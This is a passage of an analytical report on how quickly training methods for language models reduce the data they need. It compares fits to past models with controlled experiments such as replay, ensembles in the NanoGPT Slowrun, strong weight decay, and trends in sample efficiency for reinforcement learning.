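Whitfill was objecting to this study in particular when he argued that laboratories with better methods may also choose different amounts of data. He notes that experiments with fixed algorithms give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the fit to past models gives about 0.04. The halving time is proportional to this exponent, so substituting 0.37 would lengthen it from nine months to seven years. Whitfill calls this ninefold correction a first pass because the two kinds of estimate could differ for many other reasons.

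Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of 45% a year (a halving every 18 months). When the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, the estimated rate was 16.5%, or a halving every 50 months. When the correlation was −0.5, the estimate was 93%, or a halving every 9 months. An estimated halving time of 9 months could therefore come from a true halving time of 18 months, although Whitfill warns that the exact size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ.

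But the full ninefold correction is hard to believe. In Whitfill's equations, selection that makes β_data too low also makes β_year too high. If selection had lowered β_data from 0.37 to 0.04, the true β_year would be negative for any dataset growth above about 12% a year. Datasets grew much faster than that, so newer methods would have to use data less efficiently than old ones.

Some of the gap probably has other causes. Ho and colleagues note that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Leaving out the unavoidable loss could also lower the exponent, because the formula must then fit the whole loss rather than only the part that data can reduce. Ho and colleagues give this little weight, since adding a constant for the unavoidable loss barely changed their exponents. But their fit put that constant at essentially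 zero for the larger Wikipedia benchmark, while the experimental estimates that Gundlach and colleagues list for web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0. Their check is therefore weak evidence of how a realistic constant would affect the exponents.

Anson Ho called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that compute needs fall several-fold a year, because different methods and individual cases support that conclusion. This evidence is about compute and does little to support the separate figure for data.

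### Gains that grow with scale

A single halving time is also accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of data at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for compute by training models with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The loss above the unavoidable minimum was proportional to compute^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer and compute^(−0.067) for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed its exponent (−0.089).

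Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of their estimated saving comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. The total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

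If data savings behave the same way, the nine-month figure partly reflects growing models. Byrnes imagines developers switching to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaling them up. Ho and colleagues' method would record continuing progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since the switch. A developer whose dataset stayed small would see little of that gain. Ho and colleagues warn that their trend is not compelling evidence that modern methods would let very small models match much larger ones.

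Data from past models cannot answer the question. Ho and colleagues tried formulas with different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, and found that they predicted the results about as well as the preferred one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few suitable models at different scales to test the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats Gundlach and colleagues' case as conclusive. Anson Ho is more cautious because the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

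Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets, and their scaling runs all used the same web text and 40 tokens per parameter. Because data and model size grew together, the experiments cannot show whether the Transformer reduced the need for data, parameters, or both. If it reduced both in equal proportion, the 29-fold compute saving they measured at their lower loss target would mean about 5 times fewer tokens.

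The better balance between parameters and data increased the need for data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. According to the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² operations would have trained on about 43 billion tokens under the old rule. Under the new rule, the developer could reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute, but would need about 180 billion tokens, four times as many. This change cannot explain the nine-month figure, because Ho and colleagues' formula already takes the number of parameters and tokens as given. The switch to Transformers could explain part of it.

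## Experiments that measure data savings directly

Fits to past models are limited to the combinations of data, compute and methods that researchers happened to publish, whereas in an experiment researchers can choose the combination. They fix the amount of training text, change the training method, and work out how much text a reference method would have needed to do equally well. The ratio of that amount to the fixed amount is the data-efficiency multiplier.

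### How to calculate the multiplier

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give a definition that works in four steps:

1. Train a reference method on several different amounts of data and record the loss each time.
2. Fit a curve through these results. It predicts the reference method's loss, L_ref(D), for any amount of data D.
3. Train the method under test, S, on the fixed amount of data and record its loss, L(S(D)).
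4. Read the curve backwards to find how much data the reference method would need to reach that loss. This is the effective data, L_ref⁻¹(L(S(D))).

To compare two methods, divide their effective data:

multiplier of S₂ over S₁ = L_ref⁻¹(L(S₂(D))) / L_ref⁻¹(L(S₁(D)))

A multiplier of 3 means S₁ would need three times as much data to match S₂. If both methods learn from the same kind of text, better text cannot explain the gain, though it can in the estimates from past language models.

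Kotha and Liang used the multiplier to test "replay", which means mixing ordinary web text into the final stage of training on scarce, specialised text. Their models had 150 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens of the specialised text. Replay gave a multiplier of 1.09 for computer code, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.87 for instructions. The number of training steps stayed the same, so replay needed no extra compute. However, the multiplier counts only the specialised text as data, and web text was plentiful.

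### Hundreds of passes over 100 million tokens

Much larger multipliers come from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss wins. One track has almost no limit on compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this setting. They train a 1.8-billion-parameter model twice from different starting points, for 128 passes over the data each time, and save a copy after every second pass. After a warm-up, each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. The final prediction is a weighted average over the saved copies.

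The reference curve comes from nanochat, an open-source recipe for training small language models. The first two multipliers below follow from the published losses and that curve, and Mandal and colleagues report the rest:

| Method (100 million tokens) | Total passes | Loss | Multiplier on loss | Multiplier on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 | – |
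| One model, ordinary training | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 | – |
| Average of eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 | 16.0 |

For example, q0 used 100 million tokens and reached a loss of 3.003. The reference loss is 3.046 at 1.0 billion tokens and very slightly below q0's at 1.2 billion, though it also rounds to 3.003. Interpolating between these two points gives 1.196 billion tokens for the reference to match q0's loss, about 12 times as many as q0 used.

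Most of the twelvefold gain does not come from q0's new ideas. Averaging eight separate models already gives a multiplier of 10, so q0 is only 1.2 times as data-efficient with the same number of passes. One ordinary pass has a multiplier of 2.3 because the contest's model is better than the reference at this scale. Measured against four ordinary passes instead of the reference curve, the scaled-up version of q0 has a multiplier of about 3.2.

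The accuracy multipliers are less reliable than the loss multipliers. They use the average score on three multiple-choice tests, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and moving the scaled-up version's score by that much in either direction changes its multiplier from 16 to about 13 or 18. On one of the tests, the scaled-up version did slightly worse than the smaller one. The loss multipliers are steadier because repeated runs gave losses within about 0.001 of each other.

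### What the savings cost in compute

With 256 passes, q0 processes 25.6 billion tokens to match a reference that needs 1.2 billion distinct ones. If the reference trains on each token once, q0 processes 21 times as many. The gap in compute is even larger, because q0 runs each token through ten of the model's layers five times and also runs the earlier copy that acts as teacher. Going from 256 to 960 passes nearly quadruples the training but raises the loss multiplier by only 8%. The finished system also takes a lot of compute to use, because every copy in the average has to process the input.

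In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade with 200 million tokens. Their baseline model already reused its training text, and they tuned the model's size and the number of passes over the text. Increasing either eventually made the model worse because it began to memorise the text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models.

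The compute column is calculated from the sizes and numbers of passes that Kim and colleagues give. It assumes that the five models used the paper's usual settings for ensembles:

| Method (200 million tokens) | Multiplier | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 600 million parameters, 4 passes | 1 | 1 |
| One model: 1.4 billion parameters, 8 passes | 2.09 | 4.7 times |
| Five models: 1.4 billion parameters, 16 passes each | 3.75 | 47 times |
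| Unlimited size and number of models (extrapolated) | 5.17 | unlimited |

Training the baseline on 3.75 times as much text would also take more compute. If the model and number of passes stay the same, the five-model ensemble uses about 12 times the compute of the run it replaces.

The paper's headline figure, 5.17, comes from fitting one curve to the number of models and another to their size, then extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. Nobody can train such a system, so 3.75 is the better measure of what the method achieved.

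Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. It takes less compute to run than the ensemble, but producing it still requires training the eight models first.

### Yearly rates for compute and for game frames

In the NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest, entrants instead compete to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. The record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

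Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated the number of operations used for each record in the contest and found that it fell 1.61-fold a year with the same source of text, model size and loss. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 17 or 18 months. Some of this gain probably came from using less data, which Q Labs point out is one way to train faster. But Gundlach gives no yearly rate for tokens and thinks the contest provides little direct evidence about progress in data.

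Even as a compute figure, 1.61 depends heavily on the choice of dates. Gundlach treats the contest's 2024 starting point as representing the methods of 2019, and so spreads a total gain of about 30-fold over 2019 to 2026. Spread over the two years since the contest began, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year.

Gundlach also discusses a replication of the smallest GPT-2 model that matched the original on one benchmark after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. The larger figure assumes that OpenAI went through its training set of about 11 billion tokens around ten times. The replication therefore processed perhaps a tenth as many tokens but used almost as much distinct text.

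Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found a trend in data savings over time, but for reinforcement learning rather than image classification. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, for example by playing a video game, and its data are the frames or steps it experiences. Dorner took published training curves, read off how many frames each method needed to reach a fixed score, and fitted a trend to the best result at each date.

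| Task | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated movement, from exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated movement, from images | 4 to 9 months |

Doubling sample efficiency halves the data needed, so most of these rates are faster than the ImageNet estimate of one halving roughly every two years. The rate depends on the performance target, however. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, an early method, and every 18 months when it was the score of C51, a stronger method.

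Dorner did not hold compute fixed, so larger networks and repeated use of the same frames could account for some of the gain. Some of the rest came from researchers focusing on using fewer frames rather than from new methods. Two of the most frame-efficient results of 2019 essentially used a 2017 method with different settings. Until then, researchers had mostly been using more frames. The most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase.

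### Why a multiplier is not a halving time

Calculating a halving time from a multiplier requires knowing how long the savings took to achieve. The multiplier of 12.9 for q0 equals 3.7 halvings of the data needed. If they took one year, the halving time would be just over three months, and if they took ten, it would be 2.7 years. The experiment cannot settle which is right, because many of the techniques it uses are old. Mandal and colleagues trace the mathematics of averaging models back to 1995 and the practice of saving copies of a model during a single training run to 2017.

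The measured data savings can depend more on the reference method than on the new idea. In Kotha and Liang's experiments on mathematics, replay was 1.85 times as data-efficient as a well-tuned baseline. That baseline was 6.4 times as data-efficient as standard fine-tuning, so replay's advantage over standard fine-tuning was nearly 12-fold. Lowering the learning rate during the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, increased data efficiency by a factor of 28.

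A weak baseline also inflates the largest multiplier that Kim and colleagues report. They trained an existing language model further on mathematical text and found that an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one model trained on 73 billion, which they call a 17.5-fold gain. But the ensemble used smaller batches, while the single model kept its original settings. Smaller batches alone had raised average accuracy from 30.6% to 34.5% with 4 billion tokens, so some of the 17.5-fold gain comes from tuning only the ensemble.

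The multiplier can also depend on the amount of data. Kim and colleagues model each method's loss as A / D^α + E, where D is the amount of data and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If two methods have the same α and E, the multiplier is (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) at every scale. The fitted values were close enough to suggest this, with α between 0.23 and 0.24, and the gains persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens. Beyond that, the multiplier is a prediction. Because α is small, a modest drop in A produces a large multiplier. For example, lowering A by 32% has the same effect as using about five times as much data.

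Compute has a similar effect, which is easy to see in the Slowrun because Q Labs publish dated records for several compute limits. On the nanochat curve, the starting entry of 26 February 2026 has a multiplier of about 3.9. By late April, the record was about 6.1 for runs of up to an hour and about 12.1 for nearly unlimited runs. The nearly unlimited record used about 350 times as much machine time as the starting entry.

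The one-hour track comes closest here to giving a real halving time, since the data and the compute limit stay fixed and every record has a date. Its multiplier grew 1.6-fold in two months, a pace that would halve data needs about every three months. But roughly half of that growth came in the first five days, as entrants added known improvements to a new baseline, so extending the two-month pace over years would be a mistake.

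### Saving data once it becomes scarce

In 2023, according to Henshall, Jaime Sevilla thought more algorithmic progress might go towards making up for data shortages once data became a bottleneck. He expected developers to find plenty of easy gains.

According to Dorner's brief account, progress on ImageNet long came from training larger models on a fixed number of images, but later advances relied on additional images.

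The language experiments support Sevilla's expectation of easy gains. Strong weight decay and averaging several models are old techniques, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers relied on similar ones when labelled images and sentences were scarce. There is less evidence that algorithmic progress as a whole has shifted towards saving data. The experiments are mostly small ones by university researchers and Q Labs, and they do not measure what the largest developers do.

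The incentive to use more compute to save data is growing, however. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold. At that rate, compute grows 47-fold, enough for their five-model ensemble, in less than three years.
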